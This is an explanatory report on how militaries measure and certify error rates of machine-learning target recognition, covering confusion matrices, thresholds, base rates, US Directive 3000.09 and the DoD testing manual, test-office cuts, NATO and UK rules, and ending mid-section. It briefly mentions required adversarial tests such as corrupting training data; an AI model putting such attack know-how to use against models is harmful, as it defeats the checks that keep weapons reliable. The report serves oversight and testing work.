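# How militaries test and certify the error rates of machine learning target recognition

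## What target recognition software does and how its errors are counted

Target recognition software finds objects in sensor data, such as drone photographs, thermal video or radar images, and assigns them to classes such as tank, truck or launcher. Most of it now uses machine learning, in which developers fit a program to many labelled examples instead of writing rules by hand. Armed forces use it to sort surveillance imagery, point out vehicles to operators and guide some weapons to their targets. Such software is already routine in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

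Target recognition software can miss a launcher under a net or label a bus as a launcher. Before a force relies on the software, it has to be tested to measure how often such errors happen, and certified as good enough for the job. Both steps depend on what the testers count as an error, and different ways of counting can give very different error rates for the same software.

### From an image to a report

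The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Department of the Air Force, describes a machine learning model's life as a cycle of training, inference and re-training. For training, people draw a box around each vehicle in thousands of images and label it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output comes close to those labels. Inference means running the finished model on new images. Developers re-train the model when its performance in the field differs from what they expected, and the new version needs its own evaluation.

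During inference, the model receives the image as a grid of numbers and uses layers of arithmetic to turn it into measurements of edges, textures and shapes. For each of many candidate places in the image, a typical model then outputs four numbers that define a rectangle, called a box, and a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each class of object the model covers. The model tends to produce several overlapping boxes for one vehicle, so a clean-up step keeps the box with the highest score and drops its neighbours. The remaining boxes might be labelled "launcher" with a score of 0.91, "truck" with 0.64 and "launcher" with 0.12. The decision threshold determines which of these the software reports. With a threshold of 0.5, it reports the first two and discards the third.

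Some designs split the work between two models. The trade site Unmanned Systems Technology summarises an account of one such design by a vendor, Sightline Intelligence. The first model marks regions of interest and is meant to miss as little as possible, and the second classifies what is in them. Simple rules then remove implausible reports, such as a vehicle that is the wrong size or appears in only one video frame. A further check rejects objects unlike anything in the training data. Without this check, a classifier built for tanks, trucks and launchers will label a combine harvester as one of the three, because it has no other labels. The vendor says this check reduces false classifications but gives no figures.

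In the same account, the vendor correctly warns against reading a score as a probability. A score of 0.9 ranks a report above one with 0.6, but it does not mean that nine in ten such reports are correct. To learn what share are correct, testers have to collect many reports with scores near 0.9 and count the correct ones, and the result holds only for scenes like those in the test.

### Counting right and wrong reports

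The basic tool for counting errors is the confusion matrix, a table that compares each object's true class with the class the software reported. In an invented example, testers show a model 300 vehicles of known identity: 100 missile launchers, 150 military cargo trucks and 50 ambulances.

| True class | Reported as launcher | Reported as truck | Reported as ambulance | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
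| Launcher | 90 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 100 |
| Truck | 4 | 138 | 2 | 6 | 150 |
| Ambulance | 2 | 8 | 37 | 3 | 50 |

Take launchers as the only targets. The software found 90 of them (true positives) and missed 10 (false negatives), seven of which it took for trucks. It named 6 other vehicles as launchers (false positives) and left 194 alone (true negatives). Three ratios follow:

- Recall is the share of real targets that the software finds: 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%. Engineers also call it probability of detection.
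- The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that the software names as targets: 6 / (6 + 194) = 3%.
- Precision is the share of objects named as targets that really are targets: 90 / (90 + 6) = 94%.

The glossary of the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems, defines recall and precision in the same way. It also defines accuracy, the percentage of all classifications that are correct, which here is (90 + 138 + 37) / 300, or 88%. It has no entry for the false-positive rate, which is odd because that is the only one of these measures that gives the chance that a given non-target ends up on a target list.

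Now suppose the commander may also attack the trucks, and the software's outputs stay the same. A launcher reported as a truck no longer counts as a miss, because both are now targets. Recall rises to 239 out of 250, or 96%, and precision is 239 out of 249, also 96%. But the only non-targets left are the ambulances, which the law of war protects, and the software misidentified 10 of the 50 as targets, a false-positive rate of 20%. A test report that gave only recall and precision would show 96% for both but not the error rate for ambulances.

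Misidentification means assigning an object or person to the wrong class. Its most serious form is identifying a protected object or person as a target. These errors are visible in a full confusion matrix but usually not in a single summary figure.

With real images, testers must also decide when a reported box counts as a hit. They usually use intersection over union, which is the area that the reported box shares with the true one, divided by the total area that the two cover. A common rule accepts anything above 0.5. If the true box is 100 pixels square and a reported box of the same size sits 3 pixels too far right and 3 too low, the ratio is 0.89 and the box counts as a hit. For a vehicle only 10 pixels across, the same error gives 0.32, and the testers record a miss and a false report even though the box would have directed an operator straight to the vehicle. In Unmanned Systems Technology,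 the vendor makes this complaint about mean average precision, a popular summary score that averages precision over the range of recall levels and then over classes. The score also combines results from all thresholds, which makes it less useful to a military user, who will run the system at only one.

A false-positive rate requires a count of non-targets, but a stretch of empty ground has no definite number of them, so developers often count false reports per image or per square kilometre instead. With video, they must also choose whether to count errors by frame or by vehicle. Errors tend to repeat across frames, because a truck that resembles a launcher in one frame resembles it in the next. If the software misidentifies a truck in 1% of frames, a rule that requires three successive identifications would cut the rate to one in a million if the errors were independent, but the actual reduction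 is far smaller.

A reported error rate can rest on a lenient scoring rule. The National Academies report that a model called AlexNet won the 2012 round of ImageNet, the best-known public contest in image recognition, with a "top-5 error" of 15.3%. This measure counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the model's five best guesses. That may be good enough for browsing photographs, but target recognition in a missile has to be right on the first guess.

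### Moving the threshold

All the figures so far belong to one threshold. Raise it and the software reports fewer boxes of every kind, so recall and the false-positive rate fall together. Lower it and both rise. For the 300 vehicles, with launchers as the only targets, the results might run like this:

| Threshold | Launchers found (of 100) | Other vehicles named as launchers (of 200) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
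|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98 | 30 | 98% | 15% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 6 | 90% | 3% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 1 | 70% | 0.5% | 99% |

No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because some launchers score lower than some trucks. Better training data or a better sensor can separate the two groups of scores, but changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. The right threshold depends on the mission. An analyst searching last month's imagery for hidden launchers may accept 30 false reports to find 8 more launchers, since each false report takes only a minute to check. If a weapon fires without a human check, each false report may lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle.

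A developer can therefore truthfully quote 98% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate for the same model by taking the figures from different rows of the table. If an operator changes the threshold in the field, the figures used to approve the system no longer apply, unless the testers also measured the new setting.

### The same software in two scenes

Recall measures performance on targets, and the false-positive rate measures performance on other objects. Precision depends on both rates and on how many of each kind of object are present. If software with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% examines a scene with 10 launchers among 10,000 objects, it finds 9 of the launchers and wrongly reports about 100 of the other 9,990 objects as launchers. Nine of the roughly 109 reports are correct, so precision is about 8%.

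In a second scene, 5,000 of the 10,000 objects are military, and all 5,000 are targets. Both rates stay the same, so the software finds 4,500 of the targets and wrongly identifies 50 other objects as targets. Its precision is about 99%.

| Scene of 10,000 objects | True reports | False reports | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 targets | 9 | about 100 | 8% | 99.0% |
| 5,000 targets | 4,500 | 50 | 99% | 94.5% |

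The ratio of true to false reports equals recall divided by the false-positive rate, multiplied by the ratio of targets to non-targets. Recall divided by the false-positive rate is 90 in both scenes. With 10 targets, the ratio of targets to non-targets is about 1 to 1,000, so there is about one true report for every eleven false ones. With 5,000 targets, that ratio is 1 to 1, so there are 90 true reports for every false one.

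Accuracy is higher in the scene where the program's reports are less reliable, with eleven in twelve false. A program that never reported anything would score even higher there, at 99.9%, because it would be wrong only about the 10 launchers.

Test collections usually contain a much higher proportion of targets than the field does, so precision measured in a test is a poor guide to precision in the field. A third of the 300 vehicles in the earlier test were launchers, and precision was 94%. In the scene with 10 launchers, the same model, with its false-positive rate of 3%, would produce 9 true reports and about 300 false ones. Precision would drop to 3% even though the model's recall and false-positive rate had not changed. To reach 90% precision there with the same recall, the model could make only one false report among the 9,990 other objects, a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and a very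 large test is needed to show that a rate is that low.

The false-positive rate varies less from place to place, but it is still an average across vehicle types. In the 300-vehicle test, the software labeled 4% of ambulances and 2.7% of trucks as launchers, so a town with a higher proportion of ambulances would have a higher rate. A single figure such as "99% accurate" is of little use to a commander who does not also know which ratio it is, at what threshold, for which classes and in what mix of objects.

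### Where a person can catch the error

Whether a false report leads to a strike depends on the kind of system that contains the software. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the same lack of agreement behind the Pentagon's current push to put AI into weapons. The most developed set of terms comes from a US Department of Defense directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sorts weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how advanced the technology is.

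Once activated, an **autonomous weapon** can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. People can guard against recognition errors beforehand through testing and their choice of place, time, target classes and threshold. After activation, only the system's own checks remain, unless the weapon is operator-supervised, meaning that a person can stop an engagement. That person can catch a false report only by noticing it in time. According to the Congressional Research Service, the unsupervised arrangement is popularly called "human out of the loop" and the supervised one "human on the loop".

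A **semi-autonomous weapon**, with a "human in the loop", engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, identify, track and rank candidates, and the operator can reject a wrong label before firing. Errors can still occur after launch, because a "fire and forget" missile homes in by itself. The Department of Defense's directive relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. A munition sent to find any tank of one model in a valley is therefore autonomous, because the software selects the vehicle.

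**Advisory software** marks objects on an image or a map and passes them to people, but does not fire weapons. The directive excludes it because it is not a weapon system. An analyst can catch an error, a second source can contradict it, or the commander can refuse the strike, but these checks protect less than they appear to. If an analyst reviews the 109 launcher reports, keeps all 9 true ones and rejects 19 of every 20 false ones, 5 false reports remain, so more than a third of the checked list is still wrong. These are optimistic assumptions for an analyst who has to reject about eleven of every twelve reports.

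The line between software that advises and software that is a weapon is disputed. CSIS argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and directs force is a weapon system in its own right, whether or not it sits inside a munition. Its proposed definition still requires that the software can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would exclude a program whose every report needs a person's approval. But CSIS also wants the directive to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include such a program. False reports arise in the same way under either wording, but the choice would decide whether the directive's testing rules apply to the software that produces them. The directive's definitions above come from its January 2023 text, and a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

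### Terms for tests and for law

Developmental testing takes place during design and measures whether a system meets its specification, such as a required recall on a stated set of images. Operational testing measures whether the system works for its mission when typical users operate it in realistic conditions. Under the Department of Defense's manual, operational testers examine the model together with the rest of the system and its users, including whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. One measure from the National Academies is whether the human and the software together do better than either alone, or better than the previous version. According to their report, early models often do worse than the systems they are meant to replace.

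Verification checks whether a system matches its written specification, while validation checks whether it serves its intended use. Software can pass verification and fail validation. For example, a model may meet a specification that calls for 90% recall on daylight images of desert, yet be useless to a unit in a winter forest. Machine learning engineers also use the term "validation dataset" for a set of images used to tune a model during development, so a good result on it is not independent evidence of the model's performance. For independent evidence, testers need a separate test set, which they withhold from the developer and use only to judge the finished model.

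Certification is a formal decision by a responsible official that the evidence is enough for a stated use, and it covers only that use. The directive also has the military departments certify that operators have had the right training.

Distinction is the rule in the law of war that forces may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Precautions are the feasible steps that people planning or carrying out an attack must take to verify targets and spare civilians. A weapons review is a state's legal check of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the treaty's parties to conduct these reviews.

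US policy adds the unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Misidentification can cause an unintended engagement, but either can happen without the other. If an operator rejects a false report, the engagement is prevented, but the software has still made an error that testers should count. Jamming or a coding fault can send a weapon into the wrong building even after the software has identified every object correctly.

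## What United States rules require before fielding

DoD Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy that defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, is also the main US rule on testing them. It requires realistic tests of both kinds. Unless an autonomous weapon belongs to one of a few exempt groups, three senior officials must also approve it before development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service points out that the directive does not ban any of these weapons, although some news reports have said it does. The directive also does not set an error rate that a weapon must meet.

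The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The presidential memorandum that Tan discusses gave the Pentagon until early September 2026 to update it, and an update could change any of the steps described below. By law, the secretary of defense must tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

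### Which weapons need senior approval

The duty to test applies whichever purchasing route a programme takes, so a prototype rushed to troops needs developmental and operational tests just as a new bomber does. But the directive does not cover unarmed platforms. It therefore excludes a surveillance drone whose software marks launchers for the artillery, even though a false identification by that software can lead to the same strike as one by a missile's software.

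Senior approval applies to fewer systems. It covers autonomous weapons, with four exemptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects such as incoming missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects
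- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most for target recognition. A missile might carry software that finds and labels vehicles. If an operator picks the vehicle before launch, the programme needs only the ordinary acquisition approvals, but if the missile picks it, three of the department's most senior officials have to review the programme. This difference applies even if the software and its confusion matrix are the same in both cases.

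This exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, even if the weapon is capable of much more. Tan's example is the Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril. It can recognise and track targets by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision to attack. A unit could turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon by changing its procedures, but the directive forbids commanders from doing this without specific approval. It also calls for a written record of why a programme counts as exempt, before development and again before fielding.

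A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target types or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. Adding a target type can matter a great deal even when the software stays the same, as the ambulances in the invented test of 300 vehicles showed. The directive has no test for when retraining a model counts as a substantial change to its algorithms, so somebody has to judge each case.

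### What the officials check

The first review comes before formal development, which begins at a decision point called Milestone B for major programmes and after the preliminary design review for others. The second comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use, even as a prototype.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
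| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, training and doctrine allow it |
| Limits on engagements | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use take account of them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes in use and environment |
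| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions and shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Misidentification falls mainly under risks to non-targets, which the directive lists as a separate item only at the design stage, when there is no finished model to measure. Before fielding, officials verify that tests "assess system performance" in a way that fits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Read literally, this means checking that someone measured performance properly. The officials can refuse a weapon over its results, but the directive does not specify which results are too poor.

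In urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The waiver clause does not cover the separate section on testing, so the rules still require developmental and operational tests for an urgently needed weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires the department to notify it of every waiver and, until the end of 2029, to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed.

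### "Acceptable levels"

The directive does not set an error rate. The closest it comes is the glossary entry for "failure", where the Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission ...". The definition excludes "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". That exclusion is sensible, because any weapon that is used will make some errors, but the definition does not specify how many are acceptable.

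The term "unintended engagement" covers force against the wrong people or objects. It also covers "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning more than the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Officials therefore have to reduce unacceptable damage to an acceptable level, but the rules give no number for either term.

The directive provides for numbers to come from elsewhere. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The same official oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements", but only for the parts of a weapon that are not AI. For the AI parts, the matching duty is to write testable requirements for the department's ethical principles and its Responsible AI strategy. One of those principles is reliability,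 so these requirements could include an error rate, but nothing makes that mandatory. Otherwise the number has to come from each weapon's own specification, because tests must confirm that the AI is "robust according to design requirements", and a weak specification makes those tests easier to pass.

Leaving out a universal error limit is defensible. A ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles over open sea and a munition that hunts for launchers near a town face different mixes of objects, and a mistake does far more harm in the second case. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government similarly defended the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" on the grounds that what is appropriate differs between weapons and settings. The directive could still have required each programme to state its own maximum false-positive rate for protected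 objects, and to show reviewers how well the tests support it.

### What the testing manual adds

The Department of Defense sets out the procedure for operational tests in DoD Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which took effect in December 2024. The manual applies to AI-enabled systems generally, including software that is not part of a weapon. Live fire tests examine how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does to its targets.

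Each programme must write a test strategy. For every model, the strategy must include metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall" and explain how testers will derive others to suit the system and its mission. Neither this list nor the manual's glossary includes the false-positive rate. Testers could add a false-positive rate for each class under the clause about other metrics, and a careful tester would, but the wording doesn't require it.

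The strategy must also include short documents called model cards and data cards. A model card gives the model's intended uses, its limits and its measured performance under various conditions. A data card explains where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is meant for. These documents are useful mainly because they reveal gaps. If a model card lists no results for images taken at night, for example, a reviewer knows to ask for them.

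Testers also have to define in advance what would make a test adequate. The manual gives two examples:

- Diversity, or how much the test images differ from the training images. A model will do well on near-copies of pictures it has already learned from, and such a test reveals little.
- Sufficiency, or whether the combinations of features found in operations also occur in the test data. A collection may have plenty of snow and plenty of launchers under nets, but no launcher under a net in snow.

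The manual sets no minimum for either. It requires an independent test set and requires testers to plan for the fact that training is partly random. Training a model twice on the same images can produce two different models, so an error rate measured on one does not automatically apply to the other.

Test organisations must work with the programme manager to ensure that contracts provide access to the training data, the model and the training settings, in enough detail to check the developer's performance figures. Live fire tests must include deliberate attacks on the model, such as corrupting its training data or disguising objects to deceive it. After fielding, test organisations must support monitoring, including ways to switch the software off or return to an earlier version, and help detect changes in the incoming data.

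The manual covers mainly supervised learning, the training on labelled examples behind most target recognition. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The department says it will add them when test procedures mature. Until then, the manual gives testers no official operational test procedure for a language model that, for example, examines drone images and lists suggested targets. The exclusion is slightly inconsistent, because the manual also tells test planners to allow for "hallucinations", which its glossary defines as a property of generated content.

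This gap already affects current projects. *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines uses of AI in the department, including automatic target recognition and agentic AI. Agentic AI plans and carries out tasks in several steps, and developers usually build it on generative models.

### The office that checks the testers

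Each military service has its own agency for operational tests. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual, provides the independent check. For major programmes and others on its oversight list, it approves the test plans and evaluates whether the results give "sufficient confidence" that failures are rare enough. It can also grant these programmes exceptions to the manual.

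On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that the law did not require and to reduce its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists authorised civilian positions for each part of the office, which total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The group responsible for land warfare fell from 19 to 4, then rose to 5. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126, from Hegseth's memorandum, but the same reduced figure of 30. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, according to Defense News, while new units for cyber and space gained staff faster than most of the office.

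Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they each now had more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They said this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. GAO found that the staff also had trouble getting test data for about two months because work had stopped on a support contract.

The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some of the drop had causes other than the cuts. Some programmes had finished testing, the department had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that some no longer needed its oversight.

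The figure for fast-track programmes is probably more important for target recognition. The department's "middle tier" route is meant to produce a prototype or field a weapon within five years. Defense News, citing the GAO audit, reports that the oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts in February 2026, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to monitor more of them. Staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live fire tests that the law requires.

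The 110 are weapons of all kinds, and the figure does not show how many contain machine learning. The other 95 or so must still be tested, because the directive's testing rules apply whether or not a programme is on the list. But they have no outside office to read the test plan and question, for instance, why it includes no ambulances. Defense News notes that GAO identified a risk of weapons reaching troops with undetected faults, but did not identify an actual case. Because fewer people are now looking, the absence of known cases is weaker evidence that there are none than it would have been in 2024.

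GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier programmes. Congress had also told the office to report on how the reorganisation affected testing, but as of May 2026 the office had missed the deadline.

### Ten AI projects

For its October report, GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance data and helping with tactical decisions. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed* (2026) and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) report these answers:

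| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Do the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Will anyone monitor the outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |

The tenets come from a 2021 memorandum and call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. They are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the document was "a memo, right, at the end of the day".

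The six teams that had found risks may well have tested properly, and the four that had found none could be the greater worry. The answers on requirements and monitoring are harder to excuse. If the requirements leave out reliability or oversight, even a thorough developmental test can miss both. For an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must confirm before fielding that a monitoring system exists, so "don't know" would no longer be an acceptable answer. However, some of the ten projects were still at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons.

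The ten projects are a small sample of the 378 uses of AI that the department had counted by February 2026, and GAO warned against generalising from them. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, before the department's current AI strategy. By February 2026, the division in charge of Responsible AI had filled 3 of its 10 authorised positions, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and to define the role of the council that discusses these issues, but had not done either by October 22.

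In August 2025, according to GAO, the department had its chief digital and AI officer, who issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, report to the under secretary for research and engineering. The under secretary therefore oversees both the testing guidance and the setting of risk thresholds, and also gives one of the three approvals required before development.

### The argument over speed

The department's leaders think delay is the greater danger. Their January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force on a wartime footing and for metrics of how much AI helps the mission, and it sets new development timelines. According to GAO, the strategy also redefines Responsible AI by calling for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. In a speech that month, quoted by NPR, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect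 alignment". In June, President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

Hegseth had given the reasoning in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that a programme delivers something flawed. Operational risk includes the chance that troops have to fight without equipment they need. The department's delivery record lends some support to this argument. GAO found that its average time to deliver a capability has risen to more than 12 years, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). That is too long for target recognition, because a model fielded after 12 years would have learned from images of vehicles and camouflage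 that the enemy may have replaced long before.

Critics object to the department saving time on testing. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts to the test office "reckless and damaging" and warned that untested systems could endanger troops. Hegseth's formula is also a poor fit for weapons that have to recognise targets, because it trades one risk to US forces and their budgets for another. If software mistakes an ambulance for a launcher, the people in the ambulance bear the risk, and they do not gain from having the weapon a year earlier.

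Speed and testing conflict less than either side suggests. Defence programmes have cited problems found during testing as one cause of delay, but those problems existed before the tests, and finding them late makes them expensive. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the department's policies with the practice of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers from the start, test each version as they build it and collect comments from users throughout. GAO found little of this in the department's policies for major and middle-tier programmes, which account for most of the department's weapons spending. It made 13 recommendations. The department and the services accepted seven in full and five in part, and rejected one. As of March 2026 all 13 were open, with the planned policy changes due between the end of 2026 and January 2028.

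Repeated early testing suits models that developers retrain often, but it requires people who can design the tests and interpret the results. The department has been cutting those posts in its independent test office.

### A bill to put approval into law

The directive is department policy, and the department can rewrite it or waive its reviews as long as it tells Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on June 2, would make senior approval a legal requirement. It defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons much as the directive does.

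The bill would reach further into target recognition than the directive does. It would create a category of "high-consequence" AI that includes autonomous weapons and also software that supports decisions on lethal targeting, for instance by recommending targets. Advisory software of this kind is outside the directive. Before the military could deploy it, an official at least at the level of an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that the department had:

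- tested it realistically, where feasible against an adversary's countermeasures
- completed a legal and policy review
- documented its intended targets, known limits and ways of failing
- set up logs, continuous monitoring and procedures for overriding it

Congress would receive notice, with a summary of the tests, at least 15 days before the first deployment of each category of such AI, or up to 48 hours after deployment in extraordinary circumstances. One official would have to sign, rather than the three the directive requires. The tests would have to be "sufficient to assess performance", but this requirement, like the directive, doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

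The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee on the day Gillibrand introduced it. The bill lapses if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and a senator would then have to introduce it again.

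## What NATO, the United Kingdom and other states require

NATO does not certify weapons for its members. It can agree principles and test methods with them, but each state decides whether a system is good enough for its own forces. Like the US directive, NATO's guidance and the United Kingdom's rules set no error rate that target recognition must meet. But the British rules go further than the US directive by covering surveillance software as well as weapons and by requiring new tests whenever a model changes.

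### NATO's principles and its certification standard

In October 2021 NATO's members committed to six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability is the most directly relevant to error rates. NATO defines it as requiring that every application have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and be tested within them throughout its life, including through NATO or national certification procedures. The principle does not specify how well the software has to perform.

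A year later, defence ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn the principles into practice. Each member nominates one person to the board. One of its main tasks is to develop a certification standard for responsible AI, which NATO describes as a "process standard". A process standard sets steps that a project must follow, like recording where its training images came from, whereas a performance standard would set a required result, such as a maximum false-positive rate for ambulances. Software that misidentifies a fifth of ambulances could meet a process standard if the team followed the steps and an official accepted the outcome.

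NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard once the board issues it, but member states can choose whether to use it. Leaders of NATO's own AI projects also periodically assess themselves against the six principles. Self-assessment is weak evidence because the people judging the software also want it in service.

The standard has taken longer than planned. NATO (2023) announced the start of work in February 2023 and expected to finish by the end of that year. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides by a NATO staff member, lists the alliance's policy milestones up to spring 2024 and does not include the standard. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026) records the board's first meeting on the standard, but no completion by July 2024. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in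 Defence* (2024) still described the board as developing it. Even if the board has issued the standard since then, the board's terms of reference leave member states free not to adopt it.

NATO membership therefore adds a commitment for countries such as France, Germany and the Netherlands to test within a defined use case. Each country still sets its own pass mark and makes the final decision.

### Shared places to test

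NATO may be able to help more with facilities. A small country is unlikely to own thousands of images of launchers under nets in snow. A shared centre could run every member's software on the same collection, which would make the error rates comparable. The revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide testing system that uses centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. DIANA had doubled its network to 182 test centres that March, but they serve many kinds of technology, so probably only some could test target recognition. NATO was still planning to develop "a baseline recommendation of best practices" for certification.

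Since then NATO has shifted its emphasis to speed. Under a plan its leaders endorsed in 2025, it aims to get new products into service within 24 months and promises "NATO standards of approval" to build trust in them. In 2026 the alliance announced a marketplace for counter-drone equipment, where everything on sale is meant to be "NATO-tested". That label would be close to a common certificate, but buyers would still need to know the test conditions and the pass mark, which NATO's description of the scheme doesn't include.

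### Who judges the evidence in the United Kingdom

The British directive, usually called JSP 936, applies to everyone in the Ministry of Defence who develops, buys or uses AI. Its first example of what it covers is "object detection, recognition and identification software" for intelligence and surveillance. It therefore applies to a drone that only marks launchers for the artillery, while the US directive does not.

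In its directive, the UK Ministry of Defence declines to provide a scale of dependability. Confidence in a system has to match the reliance that people place on it, and "risk owners", the officials answerable for the consequences of failure, judge whether the evidence is adequate. The one firm limit is that the ministry must not adopt AI for a purpose if the difficulty of assuring the system presents too much risk.

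Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The rating determines who must approve the project:

- The ministry's second permanent under-secretary, or exceptionally a minister, approves critical and severe risks.
- A defence-wide body, such as the committee for major investments, approves major risks.
- The service or agency concerned approves moderate and minor risks, and may delegate the decision.

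The rating is based on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the planned safeguards work as intended. A target recognition team can therefore lower its rating and avoid senior approval by assuming that an analyst will reject false reports, even if nobody has yet measured how many the analyst catches. Even a careful analyst can pass on many false reports, as the earlier example of 109 launcher reports showed. The directive singles out AI that helps deliver lethal or other physical force for "special attention", but whether a project needs senior approval still depends on its level of risk.

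Each part of the UK Ministry of Defence has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure that suitable checks exist. These officers do not test or certify anything themselves, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on their first year. Local managers handle most risks and pass the more serious ones upwards.

### Targets and the case for meeting them

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. It uses "must" for performance targets, which each project has to define for the conditions in which the software will operate and demonstrate with a level of confidence that fits the risk of failure. The directive leaves the choice of measures, targets and confidence level to the project.

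Where AI replaces people or older equipment, the UK Ministry of Defence suggests one way to choose a target, called "Globally At Least Equivalent": the new system should do no worse overall than the old one. This is a sensible starting point, since human analysts also mistake trucks for launchers. To use it, though, somebody has to measure the analysts' error rate on the same images. An overall comparison can also hide a worse result for a protected class, as in this invented case:

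| Vehicles wrongly named as launchers | Human analysts | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Of 1,000 trucks | 10 | 4 |
| Of 100 ambulances | 1 | 5 |
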